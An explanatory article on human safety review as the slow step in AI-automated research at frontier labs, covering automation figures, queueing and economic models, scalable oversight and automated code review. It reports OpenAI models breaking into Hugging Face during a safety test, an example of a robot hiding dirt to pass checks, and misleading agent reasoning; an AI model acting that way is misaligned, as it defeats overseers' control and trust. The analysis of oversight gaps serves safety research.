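# Human safety review as the slow step in automated AI research

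## What people still check in AI research, and how much of the work AI now does

In human safety review of AI research, people examine AI-made code, experiments, models and release decisions, and have the power to stop or change them. This review has become a subject of its own because AI systems now do much of the coding, experimenting and analysis that produces new AI systems, a practice called automated AI research. A company can run more copies of an AI system by buying more computing power, but it can't make its staff read faster, so checking may fall behind as the work speeds up.

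The question mainly concerns the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Two of them, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), have published figures on how much of their research AI now does.

### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building one into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

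Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the process into finer steps. Researchers come up with ideas, rank them, and design experiments to test them, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run each experiment, sometimes on one machine and sometimes across many that someone has to monitor for failures. Analyzing the results gives them their next ideas. Changes that work go into a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the model. The company usually has its own staff use the finished model before releasing it to the public.

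### Who checks, and who can stop the work

People approve work at several points along this path, and they check code most often. A programmer, or an AI system working for one, proposes a change, and an engineer at the company reads it and can refuse it before it merges into the shared codebase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists these code reviews among its "blocking interventions", alongside measures such as the security around the model's weights. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it merges, and catches some bugs that engineers miss.

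People review experiment results more loosely. The researchers who ordered an experiment decide whether to believe its result and build on it, and they can drop a line of work that looks wrong. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at this judgement, including choosing which results to trust.

Large training runs, internal use and public release are weightier decisions, and company staff make them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) treats all three as gates, points at which work must stop until it has passed a stated check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people there decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In July 2026 they ordered a pause after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. OpenAI stopped reinforcement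 learning (a form of training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff tightened the research environment and extended their monitoring. Other research continued during the pause.

Anthropic has a separate review process for models before they enter internal use. This review matters more than it once did, because a model can do harm, or put flaws into its successors, before any customer uses it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that several recent incidents involved unreleased models, and that rules which apply only at public release do not cover such cases.

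Outside assessors, who work for other organisations, are in a much weaker position. They can test, advise and sometimes publish, but the company decides whether to go ahead. The terms of these assessments vary a good deal, as in Anthropic's dealings with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its deployment under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten business days of access to the model. It could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but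 did neither.

METR got much deeper access for a further review in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This verdict came nearly four months after 15 July. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

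Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. It is unclear whether there will be enough evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing were already putting pressure on evaluators in July.

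### How much of the work AI does

The clearest figures are for code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code, a programming agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and correcting itself as it goes). In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work.

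Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity much better than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from the best model then available, and the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

The quantity of code is close to the right measure of review work, because a careful reviewer has to read even the lines that add nothing to the product. If each engineer merges eight times as much code, and the engineers review one another's changes, each must read roughly eight times as many lines to keep the share reviewed (the fraction of all output that a person examines) constant. Anthropic reports that as more code moved through the company, "human code review has become a new bottleneck".

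AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code. In one Anthropic test, a model must speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In a more open-ended trial, a team of Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written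 the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index of how much of its research Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on an automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. By this measure Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous.

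OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern, although the company measures different things. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

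### What an approval is worth

On Epoch AI's scale, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, AI "leads" a task when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". A person therefore approves the result of every task in the 26%, but the definition doesn't require them to understand it. The definition covers both an engineer who reads each line and works out why it is there and one who approves the code after seeing only that the tests pass.

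The companies don't publish how many approvals are of the second kind. OpenAI's intervention rate comes closest, but Bodkin and colleagues note that a person may intervene because they read the code and found a flaw, or only because the program crashed. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

They also looked for signs of declining attention from reviewers in open-source AI projects, where outsiders can see the reviews. From early 2024 to mid-2026, a steady share of about 80% of code changes with no detectable AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer of them, and volunteers on public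 projects may not behave like staff at a frontier company.

AI agents at Anthropic produce too much work for employees to read all of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many of them instead build tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work.

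The company's safety monitoring works the same way. One automated system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People see only the 50 or so it ranks most urgent, about one in 2,000. That may be a sensible use of limited attention if the ranking is good, but people won't see the problems that the ranking misses.

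### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for the problem. In their definition, someone has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the process needs. The oversight gap is the difference between that amount and the oversight that people actually achieve:

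*oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved*

Oversight capacity, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, is a separate quantity. A company may have the capacity but not use it, to save money or through negligence. Because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile, Chan and colleagues ask whether demand for it is rising or falling and do not try to determine the absolute level. Their definition of oversight includes understanding, so an approval given without understanding does little to close the gap, even if the company records it faithfully.

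Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It frees researchers from routine coding, and they could spend that time on checking or on making models more capable. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which no employee would tolerate. Agents may also come to make fewer mistakes than people do. But they produce more code and more decisions per hour for someone to examine, and their errors may be harder to spot. Researchers who no longer work with the code themselves may lose the close knowledge they need to find faults in it. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, since the next model may be a bigger jump than the last.

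Four outcomes are possible, and a company could end up with a mixture of them. Review capacity (the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each can spend checking) may grow along with the work. Reviewers may gradually start rubber-stamping, approving work without examining it well enough to find its faults. They may leave routine checking to automated reviewers, which are AI systems that examine what other AI systems produce. Or companies may limit their research to the pace at which people can review it, by choice or because a government requires it.

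## Why a slow step comes under pressure when everything else speeds up

All four outcomes are responses to the same pressure, and a little arithmetic shows how it arises. Suppose that one cycle of research, from an idea to an approved result, takes 100 hours: 10 for human review and 90 for everything else. (These are round numbers for illustration.) AI then makes everything except review *s* times faster. The other work now takes 90/*s* hours and review still takes 10, so the cycle as a whole speeds up by a factor of

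*speed-up = 100 / (10 + 90/s) = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)*

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it has to run in sequence. However large *s* becomes, the cycle can't run more than ten times faster than before, because review still takes 10 hours.

| Speed of the other work (*s*) | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up | Review's share of the cycle | Extra speed from halving review time |
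|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 19 hours | 5.3 | 53% | 36% |
| 100 | 10.9 hours | 9.2 | 92% | 85% |

The last column shows why review comes under pressure. Before the speed-up, halving review time lets a manager get 5% more research done, which is hardly worth the risk of missing a serious fault. When the other work runs 100 times faster, the same cut nearly doubles the company's pace, even though the reviewers are no slower than before and the faults they look for are no less dangerous.

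Cutting review also becomes more attractive compared with further technical progress. At *s* = 10, a company that makes all its other work ten times faster again shortens the cycle from 19 hours to 10.9. It could get the same result simply by telling staff to cut review from 10 hours to about 2.

Amdahl's law assumes that everything else waits during the review. In practice, an engineer can start another task, and agents can build on work that nobody has approved yet, at the risk of having to redo what they build. This overlap reduces the delay, but the reviewers still have just as much to read.

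### Where the reviewers' hours go

The reading load obeys an accounting identity:

*volume × share reviewed × time per item = number of reviewers × hours per reviewer*

Review capacity, measured in the hours people spend on review, equals the volume of work multiplied by the share reviewed and the average time per reviewed item. If volume rises, capacity must grow, the share reviewed must fall, or the time per item must fall. The only alternative is to hold the volume back.

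A team that produces 300 code changes a week and reviews each one for 40 minutes needs 200 hours of review, or ten engineers reviewing for 20 hours each. If the volume rises eightfold, about as much as merged code per engineer has risen at Anthropic since 2024, reviewing all 2,400 changes the same way would take 1,600 hours. The team could add 70 reviewers, have the original ten read only one change in eight, or have them read every change for 5 minutes. It could also keep merging 300 changes a week and leave its agents idle much of the time. Or it could combine these responses. For example, 20 reviewers could just keep up by reading half the changes for 20 minutes each.

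Cutting the review of a 200-line change from 40 minutes to 5 cuts the time per line from 12 seconds to 1.5. In 5 minutes an engineer can check that the tests pass but has little time to understand the code. Good tools might make up some of the difference, for example by pointing the engineer to the ten lines that matter. The identity includes review time but not faults found, so it can't show whether a reviewer has become more efficient or has started to skim.

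Most of a company's records don show when reviewers spend less time on each change. New reviewers appear on the payroll, unreviewed changes appear in the code's history, and held-back work appears as a backlog. But a team that cuts each review from 40 minutes to 5 still has approvals on file for all 2,400 changes. The cut can go unnoticed unless someone measures how long reviews take or plants faults to see whether reviewers find them.

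### Why small cuts in review time are tempting

Work also waits in line before a reviewer gets to it, and these waits grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random, and the time each review takes varies randomly around an average (in the exact version, it follows an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones). The average time from an item's arrival to its approval is then

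*mean time in the system = service time / (1 − utilization)*

If reviews average 40 minutes and the reviewer is busy half the time (50% utilization), an item takes 80 minutes on average, including the wait. At 90% utilization it takes 400 minutes, close to a full working day. If the workload then grows by 10%, utilization reaches 99% and the average rises to 4,000 minutes. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

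By the same formula, small cuts in review time are very rewarding. If the reviewer at 90% utilization spends 36 minutes on each item instead of 40, utilization falls to 81% and the average time an author waits for approval drops from 400 minutes to about 190. With 5-minute reviews, the average falls below 6 minutes. Even if the volume then rises eightfold and brings the reviewer back to 90% utilization, approval takes only 50 minutes on average.

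Several reviewers sharing one queue can keep waits shorter than a single reviewer can, but waits still climb steeply as the team nears full capacity. A company that wants prompt and careful review therefore has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle. That spare capacity looks wasteful in a budget, and rising volume quickly uses it up.

### Baumol's cost disease

Economists have studied slow sectors since the 1960s, when William Baumol and William Bowen asked why the performing arts were always short of money. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to play a Beethoven piece as it did in the nineteenth century, while a factory worker now produces far more goods in an hour. As rising productivity pushes up factory wages, the quartet has to pay its players more too, or they will leave for other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods,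 even though the playing hasn't changed, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people want about as many concerts as before, they end up spending a growing share of their income on them.

The same thing happens to review inside an AI company, even if nobody's wages rise. An engineer who spends 40 minutes reviewing a change can't spend those 40 minutes directing agents. If agents let the engineer produce eight times as much code in that time, the company gives up eight times as much code for each review as it used to.

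How much a slow sector holds back the whole economy depends on how easily other inputs can replace what it supplies. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs producers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, the inputs are strict complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is very large, they are nearly interchangeable.

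The standard formula for combining two inputs, *X* and *Z*, with a constant elasticity of substitution and equal weights is

Y = [½·X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose *Z* is review, *X* is everything else that goes into research, and both start at 1. If *X* rises to 100 while *Z* stays at 1, the effect on output depends on σ. With σ = 0, output doesn't rise. With σ = 0.5, it nearly doubles, but it could never more than double, however large *X* became. With σ = 1, it rises tenfold, and with a very large σ, about fiftyfold. Whenever σ is below 1, the slow input caps output. Amdahl's law describes the case of σ = 0, in which each cycle needs its full 10 hours of review, however fast the other steps become.

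Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017, for both the economy in general and the production of new ideas. In their model, making something involves many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If σ is below 1, the automated tasks become so cheap that they account for little of the cost, and growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. These tasks limit growth less if machines keep taking them over. Aghion and colleagues also derived conditions under which growth would accelerate or even become explosive, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

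Unlike these essential tasks, human review is essential only if a company or a government requires it, because a model will train whether or not anyone has read the code. Skipping review may let in bugs that slow the work down, but a company interested only in capable models can replace much of the review with other inputs. Review is much harder to replace for a company that wants models it has good reason to trust.

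Review also differs from the string quartet because its quality is hard to see. If the players rush through a forty-minute piece in five minutes, everyone in the hall will hear it. But a careful review and a careless one can both end in "approved". A fault that the careless reviewer missed may surface months later, or cause damage that no one traces to the review. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after paying for it. Car repair is a common example.

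Baumol expected the slow sector to become more expensive. But when the service is a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after receiving it, the buyer can keep the cost down and get a worse service without noticing. An AI company could hold its review budget steady for years and report that its staff approve every change, while getting less and less actual checking.

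### Whether review limits AI research today

Human review is already a bottleneck for Anthropic's code. Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck to AI development as a whole if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Evidence on the overall pace of research suggests that review hasn't slowed Anthropic much so far.

The most detailed evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times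 as fast.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain.

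METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check how it reached this view or how it treated human review, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

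A doubled pace is weak evidence that review is keeping up. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and they would rise just as fast if the engineers had stopped reading most of its code. Review might not be slowing the research because the company has plenty of reviewers, or because the reviewers now spend less time on each item. METR's public figures are consistent with either explanation.

The same difficulty affects a model by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. Kwa asked what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code implies about the company's research. Kwa divided a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues, and assumed that each took half the time before AI. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusions.

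If coding and other research work are strict complements, each line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the hours they spend on everything else, and so only double their useful code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so Kwa rejects strict complementarity. With σ = 1, research output depends on the square root of the amount of code, and eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

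Lower elasticities hardly change that productivity figure, but they require more extreme assumptions about how people work. At σ = 0.5, agents would have to make coding 23 times faster, and researchers would spend only 17% of their time coding. At σ = 0.3, coding would take up about 3.5% of their time, which Kwa finds implausible. Kwa's own central estimate is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

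The estimate depends on an accurate count of code. In an early-2025 trial, METR had open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without. Ten developers completed both kinds of task, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers also ask agents for small tools and extra charts that they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues objected that the real increase in code, excluding padding and nearly useless code, might be closer to 2.5-fold. That would be only a little above the twofold ceiling for strict complements, which would make the argument against strict complements much weaker.

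Kwa's model also doesn't separate review from the rest of a researcher's work. If review had been a strict limit and engineers had got around it by reading less, merged code would still have risen a lot. Kwa acknowledges a similar possibility, that if agents speed up coding enough, researchers may have no time to read any of the code, and it may become more bloated as a result.

### Whether computing power is the tighter limit

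Computing power may limit AI research more than review does. Anthropic suggests that chip production or the electricity grid could turn out to be the binding constraint on progress, although it doesn't expect progress to stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running AI agents as possible limits. Whether any of these becomes a bottleneck depends on how well the others can substitute for it. They don't analyse review separately, but it would count as human labour, which can hold research back if AI helps with only some parts of the work.

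These economists also made a rough estimate of how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure is rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the technical bottlenecks they had considered, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

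Computing matters so much because researchers have to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

a formula that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. "Labour" here includes work by AI. Ten times as much labour with the same computing makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast.

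If computing for experiments limits progress in this way, doubling the overall pace implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. More capable models come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour's effective speed must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because the easiest improvements go first, but stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

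Cotra describes a tenfold gain as equivalent to researchers doing everything ten times faster, including reading, though they don't actually read that much faster. If careful review took a tenth of their time before AI and still takes as long for each unit of research, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at tenfold even if all their other work took no time. A gain of ten or twelve times would therefore suggest that review was a smaller part of the work before AI, or that people now do less of it for each result, but the estimates are too rough to show which.

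Economists disagree about how much METR's findings reveal about computing. Some think computing is such a tight bottleneck that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless computing grows faster too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven by labour rules out this view, though computing could still become a bottleneck later. Tadepalli replies in effect that computing may have grown faster too. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more machines for experiments, and counting those machines reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing that researchers use to test ideas. Resolving the disagreement would require unpublished figures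 on Anthropic's experiments.

More machines can't remove every delay. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Large numbers of AI researchers also have to combine their results and avoid duplicating one another's work, which limits how many a company can use at once.

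Slow experiments reduce the pressure to speed up review. Suppose that in the earlier 100-hour cycle, 40 hours go to waiting for experiments, 10 to review and 50 to work that AI can speed up. If AI makes that work 100 times faster, the cycle still takes 50.5 hours. Halving review time then raises the pace by only 11%, compared with 85% when review was the only slow step. Scarce computing also gives a company a reason to review more carefully, since catching a faulty experiment before it starts can save many hours of machine time. If faster chips later cut the 40 hours to 4, the pressure would rise again, because halving review time would then raise the pace by 53%.

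Limits on computing power do much less to reduce the amount of code people have to read, because that amount has already grown at Anthropic, regardless of what now determines how fast the company's research moves.

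## The view that review capacity can grow with the work

The most hopeful answer to the growing amount of material to review is that review capacity can grow with it. On this view, people can keep real authority over AI research without reading most of what it produces, provided they understand the parts that matter and can stop them. Chan and colleagues compare this to programming. Early programmers wrote in assembly, whose instructions are close to those a processor carries out. Programmers today write in higher-level languages and use a program called a compiler to translate their code, and they almost never read the compiler's output. They have still gained control over far more complex software, which behaves roughly as they intend.

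Programmers can ignore the compiler's output because compilers rarely make mistakes. An AI agent works from vaguer instructions than a compiler does and makes many more choices, so someone still has to check its work. Review capacity can therefore grow with the work only if more hours go into review or each hour covers more work.

### More reviewers and more hours

A company can hire reviewers, as the US drug regulator has done since the 1990s with fees from drug companies. It can get reviewers faster by using its own engineers, who already know the code. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs.

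Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 5 reviewing it. If the 20 writing hours all go to review, review capacity rises fivefold without new hires. The company can make this gain only once, and it is smaller than the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic.

If researchers spend the freed hours on making models more capable instead, the need for oversight will grow too. To track how researchers use their time, Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories such as designing experiments and reviewing AI output. It would measure whether people were spending more time on review, but not how hard they were thinking. A company might also respond to automation by employing fewer researchers, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could hold steady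 or rise for a while.

### How automation could narrow the oversight gap

Detailed logs and continuous monitoring may also make agents' research easier to check than human research. A human colleague usually hands over finished work, perhaps with a short explanation. An agent's records can include its written reasoning and its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), so a reviewer who doubts a result can go back to the step that produced it.

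Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI tools could examine these records, perhaps better or more cheaply than people. If agents become more reliable than people, reviewers will have fewer errors to catch.

None of this is guaranteed. For instance, an agent's written reasoning can be misleading or can be a justification it produced after the fact. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to measure whether oversight is working. A company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment and count how often its oversight catches the attempts. It could also track defects in real AI-made work and compare the work people reviewed closely with the rest.

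### Scalable oversight

Research on supervising AI with limited human attention has been called scalable oversight since Amodei, Olah and colleagues used a cleaning robot to illustrate the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The robot should do what its owner would approve of after inspecting the office for a few hours. The owner can't spend hours inspecting after every cleaning, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from the quick checks may hide the dirt under a rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a few careful evaluations with many quick checks, and having the system learn when the quick checks are reliable.

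Later researchers took on the harder problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling split a hard evaluation into easier ones that people, or AI evaluators trained on human judgements, can handle. Process supervision checks each step of the reasoning, not just the answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, the evidence for step-by-step checking comes mostly from mathematics and code, and it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that researchers have also begun to study how the chance of successful oversight changes as the supervised system grows more capable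 relative to its supervisor.

Most of this research is about work that is too difficult for people to judge, but AI companies already have too much work for people to read. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will overwhelm reviewers long before AI output is beyond expert understanding. They know of no research on scaling human oversight to such volumes, and no documented case of a frontier company using protocols such as debate in production.

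One experiment relevant to review volume is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and an AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using human answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see search results and evidence the AI had gathered, but not its verdict. Raters who saw the verdict and the AI's confidence relied on them too much.

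People therefore improved the result while judging only 15% of the sentences. By these figures, though, that 15% contained just under half of the AI's mistakes. The rest were in sentences where the AI was confident and people's answers didn't count.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried similar methods on 3,957 safety-related questions, with less success. People and the AI were about equally accurate (62.5% and 65.3%) but made different mistakes, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached 78%. Across 260 set-ups, the tested methods scored on average slightly below the more accurate of the two working alone. Help from the AI also made people less useful as a check on it. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while people who chose from a list of its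 suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time.

The raters were online workers, and engineers reviewing their own company's code may be better at resisting bad suggestions. But the result is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### The review tools now in use

The AI assistance that companies use in production is simpler than debate. In March 2026 Anthropic released Code Review, a tool it had used internally for months. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes how several agents search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The engineer gets a summary, plus comments on particular lines. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code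 Review*, the findings don't approve or block a change, so people still make that decision.

After Anthropic adopted the tool, the share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

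The rise from 16% to 54% means that far more changes reached the approving engineer with a specific problem to consider. It doesn't show that people were reading more closely, because Anthropic doesn't separate their comments from the tool's. The low rate of incorrect findings suggests that the tool wastes little of engineers' time, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed.

An automated review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, reviewing the earlier team's 2,400 changes a week would cost around $48,000. People would need 1,600 hours to read the same changes carefully.

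OpenAI also has an AI system review every code change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since engineers ignore a noisy tool. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

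Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worthwhile when it is at least 38% likely to be correct. If the bug would take 100 hours, 0.5% is enough. A tool that suits everyday programming may therefore fail to report unlikely but very serious flaws, unless its developers account for the time those flaws would take to fix when they set how likely a comment must be to be shown.

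Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments, but judging a comment can still be hard work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the OpenAI article, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments as wrong and learning only after an hour's investigation that they were right. Trębacz also said that colleagues were starting to rely on the tool's approval as a sign that code was safe.

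### Sorting work by risk

Reviewers already give some changes more attention than others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 74% of survey respondents would readily accept a low-risk cleanup written by AI if it passed the automated tests, without asking for further explanation. Only 5% would do so for a change to login or security code.

Meta's Diff Risk Score software predicts how likely a code change is to cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes how changes with low scores qualify for automated approval. The safest half of changes from certain pre-approved automated jobs qualify. The limit is the safest 20% for other AI and bot changes, and normally the safest 5% for human-written ones.

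Having people review only the high-risk changes could save a lot of time. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week and software labels 5% of them high-risk. If an engineer spends an hour reading each of those 50 and machines check the other 950, review takes 50 hours of people's time. Reading every change as carefully would take 1,000.

The danger lies in what the software mislabels. At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5% of the code changes that go into production cause incidents serious enough for a formal report, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). At that rate, 50 of the team's 1,000 changes are dangerous. Assume, purely for illustration, that an engineer's careful reading misses 10% of dangerous changes and the machine check misses half. If *m* is the fraction of dangerous changes that the software labels low-risk, then

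*dangerous changes that get through = 50 × [(1 − m) × 0.1 + m × 0.5] = 5 + 20m*

Meta's published results give realistic values for *m*. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), flagging the riskiest 5% of changes with an early version of the score caught 18.7% of those that caused severe faults, and flagging the riskiest half caught 84.6%. The 2026 paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

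| How the team chooses what people read | Hours of reading | Dangerous changes mislabelled | Dangerous changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting, 5% | 50 | 0% | 5 |
| Random choice, 5% | 50 | 95% | 24 |
| Meta's 2024 model, riskiest 5% | 50 | 81% | 21 |
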